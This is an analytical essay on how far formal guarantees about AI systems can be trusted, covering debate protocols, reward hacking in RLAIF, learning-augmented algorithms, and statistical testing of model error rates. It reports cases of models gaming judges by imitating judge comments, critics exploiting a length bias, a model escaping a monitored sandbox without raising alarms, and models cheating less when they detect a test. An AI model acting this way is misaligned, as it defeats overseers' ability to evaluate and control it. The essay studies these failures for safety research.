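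The tricks moved choices 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side with an even chance of winning would therefore win about 59% of the time if it used them. The estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only about 30% of participants identified the manipulated side, and those who did were less likely to choose it.

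Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, so the difference may be due to the culprits in two of the stories being easier to identify, rather than to speaking order.

The size of the shift doesn't carry over directly to debate training. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, which may have selected for strong effects. But they also told the models which tricks to use, and models trained for thousands of rounds might find better ones. Only one side used a trick in each debate, whereas in training both sides could learn it and the advantage might cancel out. The danger is a trick that helps false claims more than true ones, which the study wasn't designed to look for. Prover-estimator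 debate also leaves less opportunity for rhetoric, because the human has to judge only one narrow question at the end.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and non-experts judged the debates. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When the model argued for only one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

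Debate helped, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two options. Small groups that weighted their votes by confidence did better, with 65.3% accuracy. These judges read a whole debate on an unfamiliar subject, which should be much harder than answering the narrow final questions in a recursive debate. The safety case depends on how often people get those final questions wrong, which neither study measured.

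Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, which bears on the premise that an AI can imitate human judges. When they gave the models no instructions about prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other changes were not significant. An AI judge can therefore react to a debate quite differently from a person, even if it is more accurate overall.

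*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such mixed results. On code and logic tasks, debate helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just reporting them.

### What do models learn from a fallible judge?

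A judge's weaknesses matter most when training rewards models for finding them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the rewards. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge had fixed weights and never saw the correct answers.

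Without a debate, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them before a third of the training was over. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its reward by exploiting scoring errors.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge could then tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

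This is good evidence that an opponent can protect a judge from one debater's tricks, but the opponent can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. For the safety case, this means systematic errors in the judge can determine which equilibrium the models reach.

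The experiment is also relevant to the first key claim. To see whether training had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for critics against solvers. Both roles seemed to stop improving before the halfway point, and the results showed no clear cycles. The sketch calls for this kind of evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium.

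This is not evidence of a global optimum. When the critic was trained separately, with the correct answers, to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately, so it had an ability that debate training had not fully brought out. But when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, so the judge may have been the obstacle.

In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This is mildly reassuring about exploration hacking, but a model that is only told to answer wrongly will still give some correct answers, which training can reward. A model that is exploration hacking would avoid giving them.

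At its peak, the debate-trained model was still wrong on about 25% of the problems. Most of these errors probably occurred because the problems were hard, since even the model trained on correct answers was wrong on 23%. But Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an agent that is often mistaken would not satisfy the second key claim, even if it never tried to deceive. To reach an error rate like 0.001, an agent would have to be very capable in its field or decline to answer most hard questions.

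### A sketch of missing evidence

Buhl and colleagues would accept much of this criticism. They write that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", and that a sketch is useful because it shows how different kinds of evidence would fit together and which crucial pieces are missing. The research they list that could supply those pieces includes better debate protocols, measurements of systematic human error and ways to detect exploration hacking.

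This is a reasonable defence of a research plan. The blank boxes are more useful than a vague assurance because they show researchers what to work on. With those boxes blank, though, a developer can't cite the sketch as evidence that a system is safe, especially since all four claims have to hold at once. Better proofs, such as the one by Li and colleagues, improve the part of the argument that was already strongest. The safety case would probably benefit more from data on how often people misjudge the narrow questions that trained debaters lead them to, because even a perfect protocol can only reflect what its judges believe.

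## Which guarantees hold however badly the model behaves?

The safety case for debate depends on properties of models and judges that nobody has yet verified. Some designs don't depend on such properties because they limit the effect of bad advice, as a sound verifier does by rejecting incorrect code. Others leave control with a method that works without the model, or use a small human-labelled sample to correct the model's errors.

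### An optimizer that can overrule the model

*LLINBO* combines an LLM with Bayesian optimization, a standard method for problems where each trial is expensive, such as finding good settings for a 3D printer. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results so far to predict the score of every untried design, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. The optimizer then tries the design with the highest value of

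predicted score + β × uncertainty

where a larger β means more exploration. For common choices of Gaussian process, the regret over T trials provably grows more slowly than T.

*LLINBO* adds an LLM that suggests a design in each trial, and offers three ways to use the suggestion. LLINBO-Transient chooses at random between the LLM's design and the optimizer's, and the probability of choosing the LLM's falls to zero on a schedule fixed in advance. With the schedule used in most of the experiments, the LLM's design is used in about (2/3)√T of T trials on average, or 20 out of 900. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, each trial can score at most 2 below the best design. Even the worst suggestions therefore add only about 40 to the total regret, or 0.04 per trial.

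LLINBO-Justify calculates the value above for the LLM's design and rejects the design if that value falls below the maximum by more than a tolerance, which shrinks over time. A hostile model can then choose only among designs that score nearly as high as the optimizer's own choice.

LLINBO-Constrained lets the LLM's suggestion change the predictions. The program samples possible scores for the suggested design from the Gaussian process and keeps those above the highest score it currently predicts for any design. It treats each of these as a real measurement, averages the resulting predictions and uses them to choose the next trial, which may not be the suggested design. If no sampled score is high enough, the program ignores the suggestion. More samples give the LLM more influence. If each sample has a 1% chance of being high enough, the suggestion has some influence 63% of the time with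 100 samples, but only 10% of the time with 10.

By Theorem 1, the regret of the first two variants is, with high probability, of the same order as that of classical Bayesian optimization, and that of the third is larger by at most logarithmic factors. This holds for any "admissible" LLM, including an adversarial one. The term "no-harm" is a little generous, though, because the theorem compares upper limits and ignores constant factors. For LLINBO-Constrained, the limit is more than twice the classical one. An adversarial model could still make a particular run worse than it would have been without it.

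An admissible LLM suggests only permitted designs and uses only information available before the trial. This rules out a model with advance information about the random error in the coming measurement, because it could pick designs that will score well by luck and so bias the Gaussian process's predictions. The proof also doesn't cover a model that can alter the recorded results, which an agent with access to the laboratory's files might be able to do. The guarantee therefore depends on restricting the LLM to making suggestions.

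The remaining assumptions are about the problem. The score must vary smoothly in a way that suits the chosen Gaussian process, within a known limit, and very large measurement errors must be rare. The experiments used a different formula for β from the theorem's, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover them.

### What the LLM adds

As with the convergence proof that covers random guessing, only experiments can show whether the LLM helps. On standard test functions, GPT-3.5 working alone often stopped improving early. The LLM's suggestions gave the combined methods a good start, and the optimizer kept improving the results. With the newer GPT-5 mini, the LLM alone was about as good as the optimizer alone, and LLINBO-Constrained beat both on all three functions tested.

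Part of this advantage could come from the LLM's choice of starting designs. To check, the researchers added a baseline that used the LLM to choose the starting designs and then ran ordinary Bayesian optimization. Over 50 runs on each of three functions, LLINBO-Transient and LLINBO-Constrained had lower regret than this baseline throughout, so the later suggestions helped too. However, the prompts described each function, and one gave a better hint than engineers would usually have by mentioning a large hole at the centre, where the optimum lies.

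LLINBO-Transient and LLINBO-Constrained still improved steadily in a stress test that replaced the LLM's suggestions with random ones. Random suggestions are useless but not chosen to mislead, so this doesn't test the theorem's worst case. In the 3D printing experiment, each method had only one run of ten prints. LLINBO-Transient got the best result, nearly eliminating the stray threads of plastic that the researchers wanted to reduce, but with a single run this could be luck.

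The safeguards may also limit the benefit of good advice. In one task, LLINBO-Justify and LLINBO-Constrained reduced the error by about 6% whether the prompt explained the problem or contained only past results. The LLM's background knowledge, which is the main reason to consult it, seems to have made little difference there.

### Renting or buying skis on doubtful advice

Since 2018, computer scientists have studied similar designs under the name "learning-augmented algorithms". They take the quantity an algorithm should minimize and divide it by the lowest value possible in hindsight. Consistency is the worst such ratio when the advice is right, and robustness is the worst ratio when the advice may be arbitrarily wrong. Smoothness describes how the ratio rises as the error in the advice grows.

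The usual example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. The best fixed rule without advice is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This costs at most 199 when buying at once would have cost 100, so the skier always pays less than twice the lowest possible cost. Blindly following a forecast has no such limit. A skier who trusts a forecast of a short season and ends up renting for 1,000 days pays ten times the price of buying.

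In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018) proposed a rule with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. The skier buys on day 100λ if the forecast is for 100 days or more, and on day 100/λ if it is for fewer. With λ = 0.5, these are days 50 and 200.

| Forecast | Actual season | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
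|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 100 days or more | At most 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Short, correct | Under 100 days | 1 per day | 1 per day | 1 |
| Long, wrong | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short, wrong | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The cost is therefore at most 1.5 times the optimum with perfect advice and at most 3 times with any advice. In general, the two limits are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ. For large purchase prices, no fixed rule can lower one limit without raising the other.

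Robustness doesn't guarantee that advice does no harm, since the limit without advice was 2 and bad advice can push the cost above that. In a season of 200 days or more, the skier pays 149 after a correct forecast, 299 after a wrong one and 199 with no forecast, so the forecast must be right more than two-thirds of the time to save money on average. In a season of under 100 days, the forecast can't save anything, because the rule without advice already costs as little as possible. The proof limits the damage without assuming anything about the forecaster, but a claim that the forecasts help requires an assumption about how often they are right.

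For λ = 0.5, the original smoothness bound on the ratio is 1.5 plus twice the forecast error divided by the lowest possible cost. In a long season, a forecast off by 20 days gives a bound of 1.9. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) reduced the multiplier from 2 to 1.5, which lowers this bound to 1.8.

### When a tiny error is as bad as a huge one

Some algorithms with the best possible consistency and robustness have no smoothness. Benomar and Perchet show this for a seller who sees prices between 1 and 100 one at a time and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. Without advice, accepting the first price of 10 or more guarantees at least 10% of the highest price. With a forecast of the highest price, one optimal algorithm guarantees 50% if the forecast is exact and only 2% if it is wrong, however small the error.

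If the forecast is 50, the algorithm waits for a price of at least 50. If the highest price is 49.99, the algorithm rejects it and may have to accept a final price of 1. This one-cent error reduces the guarantee from 50% to 2%, far below the 10% available without a forecast. Benomar and Perchet call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small error can reduce its performance to the robustness limit.

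Brittleness matters for language models because even a good numerical estimate is rarely exact. Benomar and Perchet address this by lowering the acceptance threshold by a random amount. At one setting, this reduces the average guarantee for exact forecasts from 50% to 32%, but a 1% error then lowers it by only about another half a percentage point. Robustness also falls slightly. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) presents an algorithm for this problem that is smooth and keeps the optimal trade-off between consistency and robustness. But if the seller can sell a little at a time, every algorithm with the optimal trade-off is brittle, as Elenter and colleagues proved in 2024.

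### Advice in words

A ski forecast is a number, but a language model may give a plan or an explanation. In *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field up to September 2026, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that such text needs an adapter, a program that turns it into the kind of prediction the theorem requires. If the adapter always produces a number of days, the factor of 3 holds for the skier whatever the model writes. Smoothness also requires a measure of how wrong the advice is, and free text has no standard one.

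The survey found no proof that a particular language model satisfies a theorem's conditions on all inputs. The closest case is a data-stream algorithm that assumes an oracle that identifies the most frequent items. Its designers tried ChatGPT and Gemini as the oracle, but this doesn't prove that either model meets the assumption. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the model's confidence to set the trust parameter, because the probability a model assigns to its words may not match the chance that its answer is correct.

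Guarantees for individual components also don't necessarily hold for the whole system. If a bad decision at one stage doubles the lowest cost achievable at the next, a second stage that always costs at most 3 times its own optimum can cost 6 times the original optimum. The usual analysis also assumes that advice is free. A forecast that cost more than 50 would cancel the skier's saving even when it was right.

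*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by having the adviser propose the next action. Its method can be added to almost any algorithm that makes a series of decisions. With probability τ, the method follows the advice, provided the original algorithm could have made the same choice. Otherwise, it runs the original algorithm.

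Dallot and colleagues apply this to caching, where a computer with room for k pages in fast memory must choose which page to remove when it needs another. With k = 1,000, the limit for the original algorithm is about 15 times the best possible number of page loads. At τ = 0.5, the limit is 4 times that number with perfect advice and 30 times with the worst advice. For advice of intermediate quality, the analysis again assumes that errors are independent, with each piece of advice equally likely to be bad. They acknowledge this as a limitation.

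### Correcting a model's labels with a human sample

A related method protects measurements from a model's errors. Suppose a company wants to know what share of 10,000 customer-service replies are accurate, and a model judges that 80% are. People check a random 400 and judge 74% of them accurate, while the model judges 82% of the same 400 accurate. The model overestimates accuracy in the sample by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all the replies is 80 − 8 = 72%.

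This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced as a general framework. In symbols, the estimate is

average of f over the N unlabelled items − average of (f − Y) over the n labelled items

where f is the model's label and Y the human one. The model's average label is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels and leaves the average of Y. The estimate is therefore correct on average, however biased the model is.

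A better model makes the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

If the model and the people disagree on 12% of the replies, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the human labels alone. If they disagree on 30%, the margin is 5.4 points, so adding 10,000 model labels makes the estimate less precise.

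A later version solves this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. At worst, the weight is zero and the model has no influence. But with 30% disagreement in this example, the best weight makes the estimate from 400 human labels only as precise as one from about 407 human labels alone.

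In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers and agreed with people on 68% of them. If GPT-5.2 and the people each picked the first answer half the time, adding unlimited GPT-5.2 labels to 400 human labels would give an estimate about as precise as one from 460 human labels alone.

The one substantial assumption left is that the labelled items are a random sample from the population of interest. Suppose people label only short replies, which the model overrates by 8 points, but half of all replies are long and the model overrates those by 20 points. The method then estimates 72% when the true figure is 66%. The proof also requires that the model wasn't trained on the labelled sample. Most work on the method assumes that earlier results don't affect which items people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with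 Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to chatbot rankings in which past votes influence which pair people compare next.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct its scores for several models saves labels but can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 60%. The judge approves 90% of right answers from either model, but 40% of A's wrong answers and 70% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. It then approves 75% of A's answers and 82% of B's. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives 70% for A and 84% for B, which doubles B's false lead from 7 points to 14.

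Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, on biology questions from a standard benchmark. For Qwen 2.5 7B, one judge approved right answers 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but the difference was only 9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Reusing a judge's error rates across models assumes that the judge treats all models alike, which is an oracle assumption about the judge. Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by using human labels for each model's answers.

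### Tasks with nothing to fall back on

All of these proofs protect something that works without the model, whether an optimizer, a fixed rule or a set of human labels, but none of them shows that the model helps. The guarantees are easiest to obtain when the model does little, as in LLINBO-Transient, where the model decides only 20 of 900 trials. A company that wants an AI agent to do most of its research can't limit the agent's role that much without losing most of the benefit.

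Many open-ended tasks, such as writing a legal brief or designing an experiment, have no obvious fallback because no classical algorithm can do them. One can always compare an agent with doing nothing, but a no-harm guarantee then needs a limit on the damage from any single action. *LLINBO* has such a limit because the scores are bounded. An agent that can delete a database or email customers has no comparable limit unless its designers restrict what it can do.

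Reliable labels may also be unavailable. For example, the non-experts who judged debates for Carro and colleagues were often wrong. Prediction-powered inference with labels from such judges would accurately estimate how often they approve of a model's answers, but not how often the answers are right.

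## How can an oracle assumption be tested, and how much data does it take?

When a task has no fallback, a guarantee depends on what the model does, so the oracle assumption needs testing. The first step is to state it in full, including which inputs and calls it covers. "The model is right 90% of the time" could be about the average question, every question, or every retry of one question, and testing one of these claims can be useless for the others. The next step is to find an observation that would be likely if the assumption were false and unlikely if it were true.

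Two common substitutes for a test fail at this second step. A simulation that draws its numbers from the assumed distribution, like the 90,000 trials behind the 4/δ bound, gives the same results however real models behave. Good end-to-end performance is evidence that the system works, but it only weakly supports the assumption, since the system may do well for other reasons. Suppose a loop has a 95% chance of beating its rivals on a benchmark if its advice is unbiased and a 90% chance if the advice is moderately biased. If we start out thinking these two cases equally likely, a win raises the probability that the advice is unbiased from 50% to only 51%.

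### What a sample can settle

| Assumption | What a sample can do | How |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate on a fixed distribution of inputs | Measure it | Score the answers to randomly chosen inputs |
| Constant success rate | Refute it | Compare first tries with later ones |
| Independent errors | Refute it | Count how often two calls are both wrong |
| Exact Bayesian | Refute it | Check predictions for consistency, as in the martingale test |
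| Bounded error on every input | Refute it, but never support it much | Search for one bad input |
| Optimal play | Refute it, but never support it much | Search for a better strategy |

An assumption about the average error rate is the easiest to test. If the rate is p, a random sample of n inputs estimates it with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), however many possible inputs there are. For a 10% error rate, 400 inputs give a margin of 3 percentage points and 3,500 give a margin of 1.

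We can test for a constant success rate or independence only indirectly, by checking the consequences of each assumption against a sample. An assumption that passes may still be false, but any violation is probably small on inputs like those in the sample.

Tests give even less support to a claim about every input. Suppose a model always fails on 1,000 of a trillion possible prompts. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including any of them, but a loop that searches for high scores may still find them. An assumption of optimal play is similarly hard to test, because a tester can only try strategies that a person or program has found. Kenton and colleagues matched debaters against earlier and later versions of their opponents, but a winning strategy that no version had learned would not have appeared in those matches.

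### Testing for a constant success rate

If every attempt at every task has the same chance of success, tasks that have failed five times are as likely to succeed on the next try as new ones. If some tasks are harder than others, the success rate falls from one try to the next, because the easy tasks drop out first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses the same reasoning to explain why separately written programs fail together. One program's failure on an input suggests that the input is difficult.

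The earlier mix of tasks, 90% with a success rate of 0.5 and 10% with a rate of 0.01, shows the size of the effect. These are the expected results for 1,000 tasks with one stage each:

| Try | Tasks still unsolved before it | Success rate on this try | Tasks unsolved if the rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 549 | 41% | 549 |
| 3 | 323 | 35% | 301 |
| 4 | 210 | 27% | 165 |
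| 5 | 152 | 19% | 91 |
| 6 | 123 | 12% | 50 |

Anyone who logs a retry loop can make such a table by dividing, for each try number, the tasks solved on that try by the tasks attempted on it. A standard chi-squared test then shows whether the differences between the rates could be due to chance. With about 300 tasks from this mix and up to six tries each, the test would detect the fall almost every time. The second row alone would be weak evidence, since 41% is close to 45%.

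The logs must meet two conditions. First, the loop has to stop for a reason unrelated to difficulty, such as a fixed limit on tries that applies to every task. If engineers abandon the tasks that look hopeless, those tasks disappear from the later rows and the success rate seems steadier than it is. Second, the logs must count only correct answers as successes, not every answer the verifier accepts. With a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers, the apparent success rate in this mix would never fall below 11%, because the verifier would eventually accept wrong answers to the hard tasks.

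The success rate can fall either because the remaining tasks are hard or because the failed attempts in the prompt are making the model worse. To separate these causes, a tester can take tasks that have failed five times and restart them with an empty prompt. If difficulty were the cause, as in the mix above, about 12% would still succeed on the next try. If the failed attempts were the cause, the rate would return to about 45%. Differences in difficulty can only lower the rate, so if it rises, something in the loop, usually the feedback, must be improving the model's chances.

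A flat success rate across attempts is weaker evidence than it looks, because feedback that raises the rate can hide differences in difficulty that lower it. A few impossible tasks are also hard to detect, even though they make the mean number of attempts infinite. If one task in 1,000 is impossible and the others have a success rate of 0.5, the rate on the sixth try is 48% instead of 50%, and only about 32 of the 1,000 tasks reach a sixth try.

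### Three million trials for one in a million

Ruling out all but very rare errors takes far more data. If a model errs with probability p on each trial, its chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. So if n independent trials produce no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A limit of one in a thousand requires 3,000 trials without an error, and a limit of one in a million requires 3 million. If one error occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so a limit of one in a million requires 4.7 million trials.

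A model that barely meets the limit will probably fail the test. With an error rate of exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without an error. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true error rate must be about one in 60 million or lower.

The worst-case bound for debate requires a judge who is wrong on fewer than one in a million final questions. If a person took five minutes to check each verdict, checking 3 million would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Even then, the checks would only put a limit on the judge's average error rate, while the bound applies to every final question.

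Engineers ran into this limit with ordinary software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such a strict requirement can make sense for a large fleet. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

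Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a time t₀ without a failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. By the same formula, a model that has answered 10,000 questions correctly has about a 1% chance of answering the next million without a mistake. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

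Independence is especially hard to establish for reliable systems. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that vote on the output, each failing once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times as often, a year of testing still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute such a model of joint failures but can never confirm it for extremely reliable software.

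People can often test a language model much faster than they use it, which is an advantage over flight computers. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. A company that relies on a model for a few important decisions a day could test it on thousands of similar decisions overnight. But the tester also has to find out whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

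### Letting a model do the checking

The obvious way to save human labour is to have another model judge the answers, but then the tester needs to know how often the judge is wrong. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this situation. Suppose a company wants to certify that a model fails on fewer than 25% of requests, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. If the failure rate were exactly 25%, the judge would flag

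0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

of all answers. The company can therefore have the judge mark 10,000 answers, and certify the model if the flagged share is far enough below 30%.

How far is enough depends on how precisely the company knows the judge's error rates, which it has to estimate from human-labelled answers. If the model's true failure rate is 15%, a company that knew the judge's error rates exactly would certify the model almost every time. If it estimated them from 100 labelled answers, Feng and colleagues' formula implies that it would succeed only about 80% of the time. It would do about as well using those 100 human labels without the judge. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing the judge's error rates the "oracle gap".

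When failures are rare, this method can be worse than using no judge. If the limit is a failure rate of 0.1%, the same judge flags 10.08% of the answers from a model at the limit and 10% of those from a perfect model. To tell the two models apart, the company must know almost exactly how often the judge flags good answers. By the same formula, a perfect model would need about 380,000 human labels for an even chance of passing, while 3,000 would be enough if people checked the answers directly. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may also be less precise when failures are rare.

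*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) guarantees a limit on its judge's error rate only for the verdicts the judge gives. When the judge's certainty about an answer is too low, it searches the web, and if its certainty is still too low, it leaves the case to a person. A human-labelled sample is used to set the certainty threshold so that, with a chosen level of confidence, the error rate stays below a chosen limit. The 3/n rule still applies, so a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 300 labelled verdicts, and more if any of them are wrong.

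All of these calculations assume that the labelled cases resemble the rest. Fiedler's results showed that a judge's error rates may not carry over from one model to another, and when the judge evaluates agents, they can also vary with the kind of run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges of web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but 18–48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs differ from short ones in other ways.

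In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's score with the same error rates. The corrected scores were off by up to 25 percentage points and gave the wrong ranking in all 250 attempts. When people checked a random sample of each agent's runs, the average error was below 0.3 points.

They also measured how repeatedly checking the results affects a test's reliability. A tester who recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run, and stops when the result looks decisive, has many chances to be misled. Across 200 simulated tests of up to 3,000 runs each, the ordinary intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of tests. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5% of tests but were wider. The proof that these intervals are valid uses Ville's inequality, as does the proof of the harm bound for guardrails.

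### When a passed test does not carry over

A test result applies to the inputs, model and circumstances of the test, and may not hold in use if any of these differ.

The loop may select for inputs on which the model errs. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. If a program submits 100 different bad answers and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge has a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Training searches for these mistakes more efficiently. For example, the solver trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to imitate the judge's comments. A tester should therefore sample from the inputs the loop produces, and sample again as the loop changes.

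Even without such a search, the inputs in use may differ from those in the test. If some inputs are up to 20 times as frequent in use as in the test, a measured error rate of 0.1% ensures only that the rate in use is at most 2%. It gives no bound for uses that the test left out. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

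An update to the model can also make old results obsolete. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a repair to a critical program, the only way to be confident that the repair introduced no new fault is to run the program for a long time without seeing one. Establishing an error limit of one in a million would then take another 3 million trials after each update. Detecting a large change in a common error takes fewer trials. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an error rate has risen from 1% to 2%, a tester needs to ask each version about 2,300 questions.

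Tests of the safeguards around a model can also understate the risk once the model changes. The UK AI Security Institute had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, fewer than 15% of earlier models' attempts succeeded without raising an alarm in the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused to try in 64% of runs, but when it did try, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time.

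Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. Counting how often models mention being tested may miss some cases, since Anthropic found with Mythos 5 that models don't always put this awareness into words.

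There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it considers that it may be in a test, though it may not always do so. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. Adding one line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. But a tester who used the prompt with the added line and accepted cheating in up to 10% of runs would have approved a model that cheated in about a third of runs without that line.

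The 3/n rule is also weaker when a model can recognise tests. If it recognises 96% of them and behaves perfectly in those, only 4% of the trials are informative, so establishing a limit of one in a million takes 75 million trials instead of 3 million. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

More realistic tests help. In AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models considered that they might be in a test much less often than with an existing tool. Another option is to check real work. If people choose runs to examine at random after the model has finished them, the model cannot tell which runs will be examined. This works only if people can recognise errors, and if the errors that occur before anyone looks are tolerable.

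## How much should a reviewer or a safety argument discount such a guarantee?

Tests usually leave some doubt about an oracle assumption, and the same doubt applies to every guarantee that depends on it. A short calculation shows how much to discount the guarantee.

### The basic discount

Let X be the event that the system fails, and A the event that all the theorem's assumptions hold. The theorem limits only P(X given A). By the rules of probability,

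P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

No probability exceeds 1, so

P(X) ≤ proved bound + P(not A)

Suppose a theorem limits the chance of failure to one in a million, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each of its three assumptions. The chance that at least one assumption is false is at most 3 × 5% = 15%, so the reviewer can conclude only that the chance of failure is at most 15.0001%. Tightening the theorem's bound to one in a billion would lower this limit to 15.0000001%, while raising confidence in one assumption from 95% to 99% would lower it to about 11%.

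*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to rare catastrophes. In its example, the reported chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of a catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

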